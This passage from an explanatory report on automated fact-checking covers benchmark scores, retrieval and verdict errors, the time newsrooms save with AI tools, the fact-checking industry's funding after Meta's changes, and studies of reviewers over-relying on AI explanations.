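The precision of 0.88 is also lower than the simple model predicts. If articles were independent, practically every claim that passed a 75% threshold would be true, but in the test the fact-checkers disagreed with about one in eight. Chance errors are unlikely to explain so many disagreements. It is more likely that articles copied one another, the language model misread them, or the fact-checkers had reason to disagree.

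A newsroom must know which label it will act on before it can follow the advice of Arya and colleagues on when to favour precision or recall. If it drops every claim labelled "supported" and sends the rest to its staff, a false claim with that label would escape scrutiny. The newsroom should therefore set a high threshold for the label and accept that staff will read more true claims. During a flood, it might instead use the label to decide which warnings about blocked roads to pass on. A low threshold makes more sense then, because missing a true warning could lead to a death, while passing on a false one might send drivers on a detour.

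The trade-off can be put in a formula. If wrongly calling a claim supported does harm *a*, and failing to recognise a true claim does harm *b*, the newsroom should apply the label when the probability that the claim is true exceeds

a / (a + b)

If missing a flood warning is ten times as harmful as passing on a false one, the cut-off is 1/11, or 9%. For a supposed cancer cure, a wrong verdict of "supported" might be ten times as harmful as missing a real cure, which would put the cut-off at 10/11, or 91%.

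The share of supporting documents can differ from the probability that a claim is true. In the simple model, a claim with exactly three supporting articles out of ten would be true about 79% of the time if true and false claims were equally common. A newsroom that wants to use the formula should therefore record how often its past claims with a given share of support turned out to be true.

### Scores on realistic benchmarks

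AVeriTeC, a widely used benchmark, contains English claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. It gives each claim one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking. Each claim comes with a collection of web documents, including many that don't help to check the claim, so that different systems can search the same material.

Chen and colleagues tested four models on AVeriTeC in October 2026, with and without the Agence France-Presse instructions.

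| Model | Accuracy without instructions | Accuracy with | Macro-F1 without instructions | Macro-F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | 46.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 43.9% | 50.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 41.7% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 46.7% |

None of these was among the strongest models available at the time, so the scores probably understate what the best systems can do. A large model isn't always necessary. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% with a four-billion-parameter model, though it searched the live web, which may contain evidence that AVeriTeC's fixed collections lack.

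An accuracy of 77% with a macro-F1 below 50% means a system does well on common verdicts and badly on rare ones. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in the second AVeriTeC competition no system scored above 0.1 on the two classes for insufficient and conflicting evidence. This is a problem for a newsroom that mostly checks politicians, because many political claims, like the employment minister's, are accurate but misleading.

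A system can also give the right verdict for the wrong reasons. AVeriTeC's official score guards against this by comparing the system's evidence with what human annotators found. A verdict counts only if the label is correct and the evidence score is above 0.25 (*From Verdict to Process*, 2026). Suppose a system labels 77 of 100 claims correctly but has adequate evidence for only 45 of those 77. Its accuracy is 77% and its AVeriTeC score is 0.45. A buyer therefore can't interpret a single number in a brochure without knowing which measure it is. A system that Bin Rashid (2025) built for a master's thesis got an evidence-based score of 0.3423 in the 2025 competition, which is not directly comparable with the accuracies in the table.

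AVerImaTeC, a benchmark for claims that combine text and pictures, also counts a verdict only when the evidence is good enough. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, report that the best of six final entries scored 0.5455.

### Evidence that the system missed or misread

Much of the remaining error comes from the search for evidence. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier agents reached between 54.2% and 72.8% accuracy on evidence they found themselves, but over 81.6% on evidence that people collected. Even with good evidence, they could still get more than one verdict in ten wrong.

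Pavlíček and colleagues separated the two kinds of error by checking the same 293 claims twice. They first gave the system small collections containing only evidence that annotators had selected, so that almost any search would find it. Then they had it search the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and neither repeated searches nor the agent recovered the loss.

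When it ran a single search on the small collections, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence either supported or refuted, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model itself gave that answer for 15 of these 33. For the other 18 it reached a verdict, but automatic validation rules overturned it. The rules were meant to catch unsupported verdicts, for instance by requiring at least one passage that the model had marked as agreeing with its verdict. On AVeriTeC, they reduced accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

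One of these claims stated that Labor Day, the American holiday, could not honour workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence stating that it does. The model's written reasoning correctly concluded that this sentence refuted the claim, but the model entered "supported" as its verdict, an error that a better search would not have prevented. The validation rules then found no passage supporting that verdict and changed it to "not enough information". When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical evidence to ten models from eight families, they again saw models declining to decide and rules overturning verdicts, so the problem is not limited to one model.

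Evidence can also get lost when software splits a long page into pieces before searching it. *SEEK* (2026) gives the example of a Hindi article about a viral post, which claimed that a police inspector worked in the same area where her father drove a rickshaw. The first piece of the article contained the claim and the start of the investigation. The correction, that her father doesn't drive a rickshaw and the family owns several shops, was in the next piece. A model given only the first piece would get the false story from a fact-checker's own article, without the refutation.

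### How verdicts go wrong

The answer "not enough information" can mean that no evidence exists, that the search missed it, or that the model failed to use it. An editor can tell these apart by looking at the retrieved passages. If the passages settle the question, the model or its validation rules are at fault. If a person quickly finds better evidence, the search is at fault. If neither is true, the evidence may not exist yet.

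This last case is common in breaking news. In the first hour after the port fire, the search may return only posts repeating the rumour and old articles about the port. RealTiCheck checks only whether the available evidence supports a claim, so a true report that nobody has confirmed yet gets the same label as an invented one. Readers could easily take "not supported" to mean "false". A verdict may be unreliable if it is based on very few documents or changes when the system repeats the search a few hours later. The verdict should therefore show when the search was run, and the newsroom should schedule another search.

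Later the problem may be that too many documents repeat the same source. Suppose eight articles say the port has closed, but all of them rewrite one agency report, while two reporters at the harbour describe ships still unloading. Then 80% of the documents support the claim, enough to pass a 75% threshold, but only one of the three original sources does. If eight independent reports each had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were wrong would be about three in a million, but for eight copies of one such report it would still be 20%.

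Copied articles often share a quotation, an unusual phrase or the same misspelt name, and appear close together in time. The instructions that Chen and colleagues derived from the Agence France-Presse guidelines include a procedure for judging whether sources are independent. A system that counts documents could use a similar procedure to group articles by origin before calculating their share. Grouping also makes it harder to sway the verdict by publishing the same false story on many sites.

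A system can find accurate sources and still reach the wrong verdict when a claim uses a true statistic to mislead, as the employment minister's does. Fact-checkers can recognise this error when they agree with every piece of evidence but still reject the verdict. The system would do better to search for what the minister left out, such as the figures for earlier years. If the figure a year before she took office was 220,000, the fall since then is 9% instead of a third. Systems score very low on AVeriTeC's class for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking, which suggests that they seldom make such comparisons successfully.

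Photographs can mislead in a similar way when a real picture has a false caption. A post about the port might use a photo of another harbour that burned eight years ago. If there is also a fire today, a search on the caption will find news that seems to confirm the whole post. A reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture, can expose the mistake by finding the photo on a page older than the event. Drchal (2026) explains in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that a verdict on such a post depends on the text, what the image shows, whether someone has edited it and whether the context is right. His system, which came third in the AVerImaTeC competition, makes one reverse image search for each picture and one request to a language model for each claim.

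In the overnight test of 82 photos that Caulfield described, many of the agent's checks traced a new photo to an older one, sometimes one that fact-checkers had debunked ten years earlier. But an image search that finds nothing doesn't prove a picture is new. The search engine may never have indexed a page containing the original, and an AI-generated picture may have no original. One of Caulfield's photos carried SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated content, but his software could not read it and had to look for other evidence.

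A system can also reach a correct verdict because its model learned the answer in training. Fact-checks are public, so a model's training data from 2025 web pages probably includes articles about many claims from 2024. The model can then give the right verdict on those claims even after a useless search, so its score overstates how well it would handle new ones. A search during a test can similarly inflate the score if it finds the fact-check from which the benchmark took its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite research that found such leaked evidence for most of the misinformation claims in one dataset.

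Researchers can reduce both problems by using claims newer than the model's training data and excluding documents published after the claim. *VeriTaS* (2026) does this with a benchmark that adds new claims over time. For the first quarter of 2026, it tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without web search. Gemini 3 Flash came second overall, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a newsroom can't assume a company's largest model is its best at fact-checking.

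Chen and colleagues also used a set of claims from November 2023 onwards because GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Those claims would be a weak test for a model trained in 2026, so date limits need updating as models change. A newsroom can run its own check by turning off web search and asking for verdicts on past claims. If accuracy hardly changes, the model is relying on memory. The newsroom can also change a number in a well-known claim and see whether the verdict changes to match the evidence.

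### What a fact-checker needs to retrace a verdict

The fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted explanations that they could use to repeat the check. Such an explanation has to trace how the model reached its verdict, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. For the employment minister's claim, it might read:

"The statistics office's table gives 300,000 unemployed people under 25 in the quarter when the government took office and 200,000 in the latest quarter, a fall of one third. The starting quarter was the worst of a recession. The office's survey shows that 40,000 young people stopped looking for work during the period and no longer count as unemployed. Twelve news reports repeat the minister's figure, but all cite her interview, so they count as one source. The search found no document explaining why she chose this starting date.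 The verdict is mixed."

The fact-checker can confirm or correct each sentence of the software's explanation. The software should link every figure to the exact passage or table cell it came from, give the date of each document and save a copy in case the page changes. It should also list its search queries and the documents it rejected, so that the fact-checker can see whether a filter wrongly removed any evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeating the same request can produce a different verdict, so the software should also record the model's version and the time of the check.

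Common technical explanations provide only part of this. Warren and colleagues describe methods that highlight influential words, state rules, show how a small change to the claim would alter the verdict, compare the claim with similar past ones or summarise the evidence. Highlighted words may show which part of the minister's sentence affected the model, but they don't lead the fact-checker to the statistics office's table. Methods that summarise evidence often rely on an existing fact-checking article, so they don't help with a new claim.

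A summary may also fail to match the verdict. In the Labor Day example, the written reasoning was correct but the final label was wrong, so a reader who saw only one of them would not have noticed the conflict. The display should therefore show the model's original verdict and reasoning next to any change made by a validation rule, so that an editor can correct the label in seconds without repeating the search.

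Confidence scores need an explanation too. Warren and colleagues noticed that fact-checkers paid close attention to the scores their tools displayed. A score of 80% could mean that eight out of ten documents support a claim, that the model rates its own certainty at 0.8, or that four out of five past verdicts with this score were right. Fact-checkers can use the score to judge how often to expect a mistake only if it has the third meaning, and the developer can report that kind of score only after comparing many earlier verdicts with those of people.

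## Measuring the labour saved

Retracing the steps behind a verdict takes time, which a newsroom has to subtract from the time the tool saves. The fair comparison is between total working time per published check with and without the tool. With the tool, that total includes reviewing its output, redoing drafts that fail the review and correcting errors the review misses.

### A worked example

Suppose a check takes 120 minutes by hand. With the tool, a fact-checker spends 30 minutes reviewing each draft and has to redo one draft in five by hand. The average is

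30 + 0.2 × 120 = 54 minutes

which looks like a saving of 55%. But suppose also that 5% of the accepted drafts are wrong, and that each takes 300 minutes to put right after publication, because staff must answer complaints, repeat the check and alert everyone who reused it. The newsroom accepts 80% of drafts, so these errors add

0.8 × 0.05 × 300 = 12 minutes

per check. The full figure is 66 minutes and the saving is 45%. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows.

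| Assumption changed | Minutes per check | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 45% |
| Review takes 60 minutes | 96 | 20% |
| Staff redo half of the drafts | 97.5 | 19% |
| 15% of accepted drafts are wrong | 90 | 25% |
| Each error takes 3,000 minutes to correct | 174 | −45% |

Checks done by hand contain errors too. If 2% of them need the same 300-minute correction, the manual figure rises to 126 minutes. The figure with the tool rises to about 67 minutes, because staff also make mistakes in the drafts they redo.

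The total should also include time spent on drafts that never lead to a published check and time spent introducing the tool. If setup and training take 40 hours and the tool saves 54 minutes per check, the newsroom needs about 45 checks to recover that time. Time spent waiting for a ministry to call back doesn't count, because the fact-checker can work on something else in the meantime.

### Why a stopwatch misleads

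*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) takes its title from a story about the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds, then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo, an independent researcher, argues that many claims about time saved by AI leave out the time lost as a result of using it.

Two analysts might each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other skims it and finishes in six, leaving both errors in place. Judged by time alone, the second analyst did better. Lijo recommends timing the whole job with and without AI, and having someone audit the finished work without knowing which pieces involved AI.

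If the tool saves time but lets more errors through, these two results give a break-even cost per error:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

In the worked example, the tool saves 66 minutes per check, before counting the time spent dealing with errors. It also adds four errors per 100 checks, assuming checks by hand contain none. The tool therefore saves time overall only if an error takes less than 66 / 0.04 = 1,650 minutes, or 27.5 hours, to deal with on average. A newsroom can usually judge whether an error would take more or less time than that, even if it seldom knows the exact figure. Correcting a date probably takes much less, but dealing with a false accusation that a politician lied could take much more if lawyers become involved. Poynter found that lawsuits affected 20.4% of fact-checking organisations in 2025, though it did not link the lawsuits to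 errors.

Lijo applied the formula to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. The break-even time was about 47 minutes, so AI saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than that.

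Review time also limits the saving. OpenAI announced that models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. Those tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's output took 109. Lijo calculates that if experts review everything, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every draft is perfect. In the fact-checking example, the limit is 120 / 30, or four times. A tool that only writes the article has a lower limit. If writing takes 30 of the 120 minutes, even perfect text that needed no review would save only 25% of the time.

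The choice of average matters too, especially in fact-checking, where some claims take an hour and others weeks. Suppose a tool cuts one check from 60 minutes to 30 but lengthens another from 600 to 660. The average of the two percentage changes is a 20% saving, yet the newsroom has spent 30 more minutes in total. Managers usually want to know total hours, so they should add up the minutes before comparing. Lijo found that the same data on experienced software developers, collected by the research group METR in early 2025 when the tools were weaker, supported a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the average used. The developers misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a good reason not to rely on asking staff how much time they save.

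### An experiment on AI reviewers

Lijo also modelled how long a sensible worker would look for errors. The worker stops when the chance of finding another error no longer justifies the time. If the drafts improve, the worker checks less, and about as many errors remain as before. Quality improves only once the drafts are so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. A worker who overestimates the drafts stops too early, which saves time at first, but the later losses are greater. The quantities depend on assumptions about how quickly people find errors, but the result about overestimating the drafts holds under any of them.

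To test this, Lijo ran an experiment in which all the workers were AI agents. Each draft gave nine figures from the quarterly accounts of three companies, and some drafts contained one planted error. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of the accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as ten hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

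When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer nearly always checked all nine lines or none. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked none in three quarters of the reviews. At 10% and above, the reviewer checked all nine in every review.

Lijo then used 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. None did when the reviewer was given the true rate. Based on the times in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and caused 135 minutes of later work. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified reduced the share of briefs with an error only slightly, to 17.5%. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so all the remaining errors came from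 lines it never checked.

The experiment tested one model following costs written into its instructions, so it can't show how human fact-checkers would behave. It still shows that time alone can be a badly misleading measure of productivity, because the misinformed reviewer would have appeared more productive.

Review can also waste time. Another part of the experiment compared Sonnet working alone with Sonnet reviewing a cheaper model's drafts. Neither method let any errors through, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as Sonnet alone. Before a newsroom drops review, it needs good evidence that the drafts are reliable. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, it must audit roughly 300 drafts and find no errors (the number is roughly 3 divided by the chosen limit). A newsroom that publishes 20 checks a month would need 15 months, and the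 developer may well replace the model in that time.

### Studies that timed people

The clearest data on how long professionals take to check claims dates from 2020 and comes from the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that publishes an annual report on world energy. The 2018 edition had 661 pages and 1,539 numerical claims. Three experts checked each claim, and the whole process took months. Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues built a tool to speed up this checking, which they describe in *Scrutinizer* (2020).

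To check the claim that world electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, for instance, an expert has to find the right table, row and columns, then write a query that calculates the growth rate. Scrutinizer used four classifiers to predict the table, row, columns and formula. It then tried possible combinations and showed the results to the expert, who confirmed or corrected them.

In the test, seven of the agency's experts had 20 minutes to check as many of the same 40 claims as they could, three using their normal spreadsheets and databases and four using Scrutinizer. The researchers had altered about a quarter of the claims to make them false. The experts working by hand averaged 7 claims, at about 2.9 minutes each, while those using Scrutinizer averaged 23, at about 0.9 minutes each. On claims of equal complexity, the tool cut the time by more than half.

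The experts who used the tool wrongly rejected a few correct claims. A majority vote among any three of them removed these errors, but three experts together spend 2.6 minutes per claim (about 0.9 minutes each), hardly less than one expert working by hand. The extra time matters less at the agency, where three experts check every claim anyway, than it would in a newsroom with one fact-checker per claim.

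The test conditions also favoured Scrutinizer. The researchers had trained it on all the checked claims, including the test claims, and they picked test claims that needed one of the ten most common formulas. They then simulated a team starting without training data and estimated that checking the whole report would take 1.7 weeks instead of 4.1, but the simulation relied on times from the same small experiment. The experts' task was also much narrower than a journalist's, because the answer was always in the agency's own tables and nobody had to search the web, telephone a ministry or write an article.

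No published study seems to have timed professional fact-checkers on public claims with and without a current language model. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) timed 22 members of the public as they checked articles based on data, using both AI and manual tools. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and produced six verdicts each, or about four minutes per verdict. All the participants had the tools during the timed sessions, so these figures don't measure how much time the tools saved. Participants used the automatic checker on 57.7% of the claims they investigated, but named it as the most helpful tool for only 22.6% of their verdicts. They also added 73 claims by hand to the 88 that the software had detected.

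Surveys show that fact-checkers use AI widely, but not how much time it saves them. In early 2026, Poynter surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries about their work in 2025. Of these, 53.3% had made AI tools part of their work and another 27.7% had tested but not adopted them. Only 5.1% used no AI, down from 20% a year earlier. The most common use was research, at 77.4%, followed by translation, at 55.5%, while 30.7% used AI for writing or editing. Almost half named high costs as an obstacle, and 36.5% complained of poor support for languages other than English. A newsroom that works in one of those languages may have to redo more drafts, so savings measured in English may be larger than its own.

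A newsroom can measure the labour saved by running its own trial. It should randomly assign claims to be checked with or without the tool, because staff who choose for themselves will probably give the tool the easy ones. Staff should record all their working time, including time spent on abandoned drafts, and an editor who doesn't know which method produced each check should look for errors. A fairly small trial can detect only large effects. METR's study covered 246 programming tasks and could reliably detect only a difference of about 25%. Lijo estimates that detecting a 10% difference would have taken about 1,350 tasks.

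### Is manual fact-checking over?

Caulfield makes the boldest case for a large saving. After his agent checked 82 photos overnight, he predicted that by mid-2027 every fact-checker would be supervising batches of checks run by AI. He expects the profession to thrive and still wants people to validate the results.

One of the photos supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found an interview suggesting that the two first met around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, and found the publisher's announcement that the Xbox version would not go on sale until June 2005. Caulfield points out that even an experienced fact-checker might have missed that detail.

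He says the agent saves hours, but gives neither the time he spent reviewing the 82 checks nor the number of errors he found. The review would take about 14 hours at 10 minutes per check, or about 41 hours at 30 minutes, compared with 164 hours to do the work by hand at 120 minutes per photo. The saving would be large even with a slow review, unless the agent made many errors that a reviewer missed.

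Caulfield concedes that many of the agent's 82 checks relied on older fact-checks. But he argues that most fact-checking rehashes earlier work anyway, and that this work can be hard to find. Fact-checkers sometimes spend an hour on a claim before discovering that a colleague elsewhere has already dealt with it.

This is a good answer for today's labour, because fact-checkers still spend less time searching. The objection is stronger for the future, since the agent can only find old fact-checks if someone has published them. The *San Andreas* photo is a partial counterexample, because its evidence came from an interview and a company announcement, which would exist even if there were no fact-checkers.

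Photos are also easier to check than many political claims, because finding the original picture may be enough. To check the employment minister's claim, someone would still have to phone the ministry. Caulfield's forecast is therefore more plausible for teams that mainly debunk viral images than for teams that check politicians' claims.

### More checks or fewer staff

A newsroom can use the time it saves to publish more checks or to employ fewer fact-checkers. If five fact-checkers need 66 minutes per check instead of 120, they can publish 82% more checks, or their employer can keep three of them and publish as many as before. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026), in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation*, list staff cuts among fact-checkers as an economic risk of automation. They adapted this from a general list of generative AI risks, so they are warning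 of a possibility rather than reporting job losses.

Staff numbers have fallen while AI use has grown. In Poynter's survey, 38.3% of organisations cut full-time staff in 2025 and 23.4% added some, compared with 14.9% and 42.6% the year before. AI is probably not the main reason for the cuts, since 89.1% named funding as one of their biggest challenges and only 5.8% expected AI to take the lead in their work within three years.

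There is little sign so far that fact-checkers are using AI to expand their coverage. The share of organisations that checked claims in a given subject fell for every subject in the survey, and for climate science it dropped from 75.2% to 55.5%. These figures measure the range of subjects, not the number of checks, so a team could have published more on fewer topics. Coverage might also have shrunk further without AI.

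Much of the financial trouble goes back to Meta. In 2016 the company began paying fact-checking organisations to rate posts on its platforms, and it used the ratings to add context to posts or show them to fewer people. In January 2025 it announced the end of this programme in the United States, which it replaced with Community Notes. In this system, modelled on X's, users write corrections that appear if raters who usually disagree find them helpful.

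| Fact-checkers' funding (Poynter) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revenue from Meta's programme | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of revenue from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |
| Average share of revenue from TikTok's programme | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Organisations taking part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |

The programme continues in other countries, and many organisations still depend on it. Among participants, 37.7% got more than half of their 2025 revenue from Meta. The Reporters' Lab counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped publishing. One was Logically Facts, an Irish organisation that closed after losing its income from Meta and TikTok. *The Washington Post* dropped its Fact Checker column after almost 20 years, when the journalist who wrote it took a buyout.

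Further losses may follow in Latin America, where Meta announced in September 2026 that it would test Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations, warned that the notes could gradually replace a programme that includes 14 organisations in the region. *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, for now, Meta is keeping the programme and not showing the test notes to the public.

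Meta says its Community Notes in the United States label twice as many posts on a given day as its old professional fact-checking programme did. But users and professionals seem to choose different posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at Instagram posts that Agence France-Presse's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a note. The posts without one included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud. The sample comes from a single fact-checking organisation, so it can't show how accurate or useful the other notes are, but it suggests that the notes are a poor substitute for the checks Meta used to pay for.

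Fact-checkers are looking for other customers. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, quotes the media executive Peter Erdelyi, who suggested monitoring misinformation for insurers or writing guides for pharmacists. Of the 20 organisations Erdelyi had studied, only two or three relied on donations alone. Labour-saving software could make such services cheaper to provide. But if paying customers choose the subjects, fact-checkers may spend the time saved on claims that matter to insurers and leave ministers' claims unchecked.

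AI companies are another possible source of income, because their products use fact-checkers' work. According to News Machines' *How Full Fact scales human fact-checking with AI*, Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, has argued that fact-checkers' data is valuable for training models to recognise deception. So far the companies have paid little for it. Only 2.9% of the organisations in Poynter's survey made a formal agreement with an AI company in 2025, while 62.8% let AI companies' software copy their websites. At the GlobalFact conference in June 2026, Angie Drobnic Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, said that AI-generated summaries were eroding fact-checkers' business models. An organisation loses the chance to ask readers for donations if they get its verdict from a summary and never visit its site.

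### What automated systems lose when people publish less

Fact-checking software depends on published human checks. Claim matching searches an archive of them, evidence retrieval often finds a fact-checker's article first, and benchmarks such as AVeriTeC take their claims from fact-checkers. A decline in human fact-checking would therefore make automated systems less useful and harder to evaluate.

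The effect on labour is easy to estimate with invented figures. Suppose a reviewer needs 10 minutes when the software finds an earlier check of the same claim, and 66 minutes when it doesn't. If 60% of claims have an earlier check, the average is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 66 = 32.4 minutes

If the share falls to 40%, the average rises to 43.6 minutes, an increase of about a third, although the software is as good as before.

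The decline would be gradual, because old checks remain useful for as long as they stay online and old falsehoods keep returning. It would appear first in checks of new claims, and in languages and countries that have only one or two fact-checking organisations. Some evidence would never exist, so even a very capable model could not find it by searching. For example, a press office's explanation of its figures may be online only because a fact-checker asked for it and published the answer.

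Automated systems could fill part of the gap by publishing their own checks. Many claims need only documents that are already online, as the *San Andreas* photo did, and a good agent could add thousands of such checks to the archive. But in the worked example, 5% of the drafts that passed human review were wrong. Once an error is published, other systems could count copies of it as separate sources. To prevent this, publishers would have to label machine-written checks and link each one to its original evidence, so that later systems can use the evidence instead of copying the verdict.

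## Keeping the fact-checker's own judgement

Newsrooms rely on human reviewers to stop wrong drafts before publication. This only works if the reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the software, and experiments suggest that people often aren't.

### How little a reviewer can add

Suppose a claim-verification model labels claims true or false and is right 85% of the time. A reviewer accepts 95% of its right verdicts and catches 30% of its wrong ones, and the newsroom publishes the opposite verdict whenever the reviewer rejects one. The share of published verdicts that are right is

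0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.8525

Together, the reviewer and the model are only slightly more accurate than the model alone. Over 2,000 claims, the reviewer corrects 90 of the model's 300 wrong verdicts but overturns 85 right ones, a net gain of five. If the reviewer corrected 70% of the wrong verdicts, or 210, and still overturned 85 right ones, the pair would be right about 91% of the time.

If the model's accuracy is *m* and the reviewer accepts a share *a* of its right verdicts, the reviewer improves the result only by catching more than this share of the wrong ones:

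m(1 − a) / (1 − m)

With *a* at 95%, the requirement rises steeply as the model improves.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong verdicts the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|
| 85% | 28% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |
| 97% | Impossible |

If a tool's verdicts are 97% accurate, a reviewer who caught every error but also overturned one right verdict in 20 would add more errors than they fixed. A newsroom can avoid most of this harm by treating a rejection as a reason to do more research instead of publishing the opposite verdict. Rejecting a right verdict then mainly wastes time, and accepting a wrong one is the greater danger.

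### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The reviewer who catches 30% of wrong verdicts has an over-reliance rate of 70% and an under-reliance rate of 5%. Measuring either rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers often plant the errors themselves. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip with a chatbot. The researchers inserted plausible errors into the chatbot's answers and measured how far these affected the finished work.

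A reviewer's overall acceptance rate doesn't show whether they accept the right verdicts. If 70% of the software's verdicts are right, a reviewer who accepts 70% of them at random would judge only 58% correctly (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though their acceptance rate matches the software's accuracy.

Measuring over-reliance also requires knowing how people would have done without help, since the claims that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, therefore counted over-reliance only where people with AI help did worse than people without it. If unaided reviewers misjudge 40% of the claims that the model gets wrong, and reviewers who see its verdict misjudge 55%, the verdict accounts for 15 percentage points. The study acknowledges that this measure is also imperfect, because a model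 that reaches a wrong verdict may still supply useful evidence.

### Explanations against evidence

Developers often add a written explanation so that people can judge whether a verdict is sound. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Each judged 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and deliberately made them hard to verify. The explanations came from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16, which differed in what they saw besides the claim.

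| What participants saw | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| An explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and an explanation with a verdict | 87% | 43% |

Overall, passages raised accuracy from 59% to 73% and explanations raised it to 74%. Participants took one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But when the model was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. The model's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so participants who read explanations would have scored slightly higher overall by accepting every verdict.

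Contrasting explanations, one for each side, greatly reduced over-reliance. They also lowered participants' accuracy from 87% to 73% where the model had been right, because participants now had to decide which side to believe. For the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the refuting explanation correctly put him fifth, but the supporting one put him third and looked just as convincing. Overall, participants were no more accurate with contrasting explanations, or with the passages and an explanation together, than with the passages alone.

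GPT-3.5 is obsolete, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. People's reaction to a plausible explanation may have changed less. In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues reported a comparison with 162 members of the American public. A model had extracted details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about endangered animals. The researchers replaced some of these details so that 30% were wrong. Participants then checked the details against the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs or a model's explanation.

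| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others. With 30% of answers wrong, the over-reliance rate is

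(share accepted − share judged correctly + 0.30) / 0.60

Overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so the explanations would have looked better in a trial that measured only speed and accuracy. Yet people who read them accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who read the three paragraphs. The paragraphs led to under-reliance instead, perhaps because participants rejected an answer when the paragraphs didn't settle it. For answers that summarised several parts of an article, people with the full text judged more accurately than those with explanations.

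This test involved checking answers against a known source, which is more like checking a draft against its documents than investigating a minister's claim. The researchers also instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that a different AI would check whether each answer was correct. A model free to disagree with the answers would probably have misled fewer people.

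### An experiment in which explanations did no measurable harm

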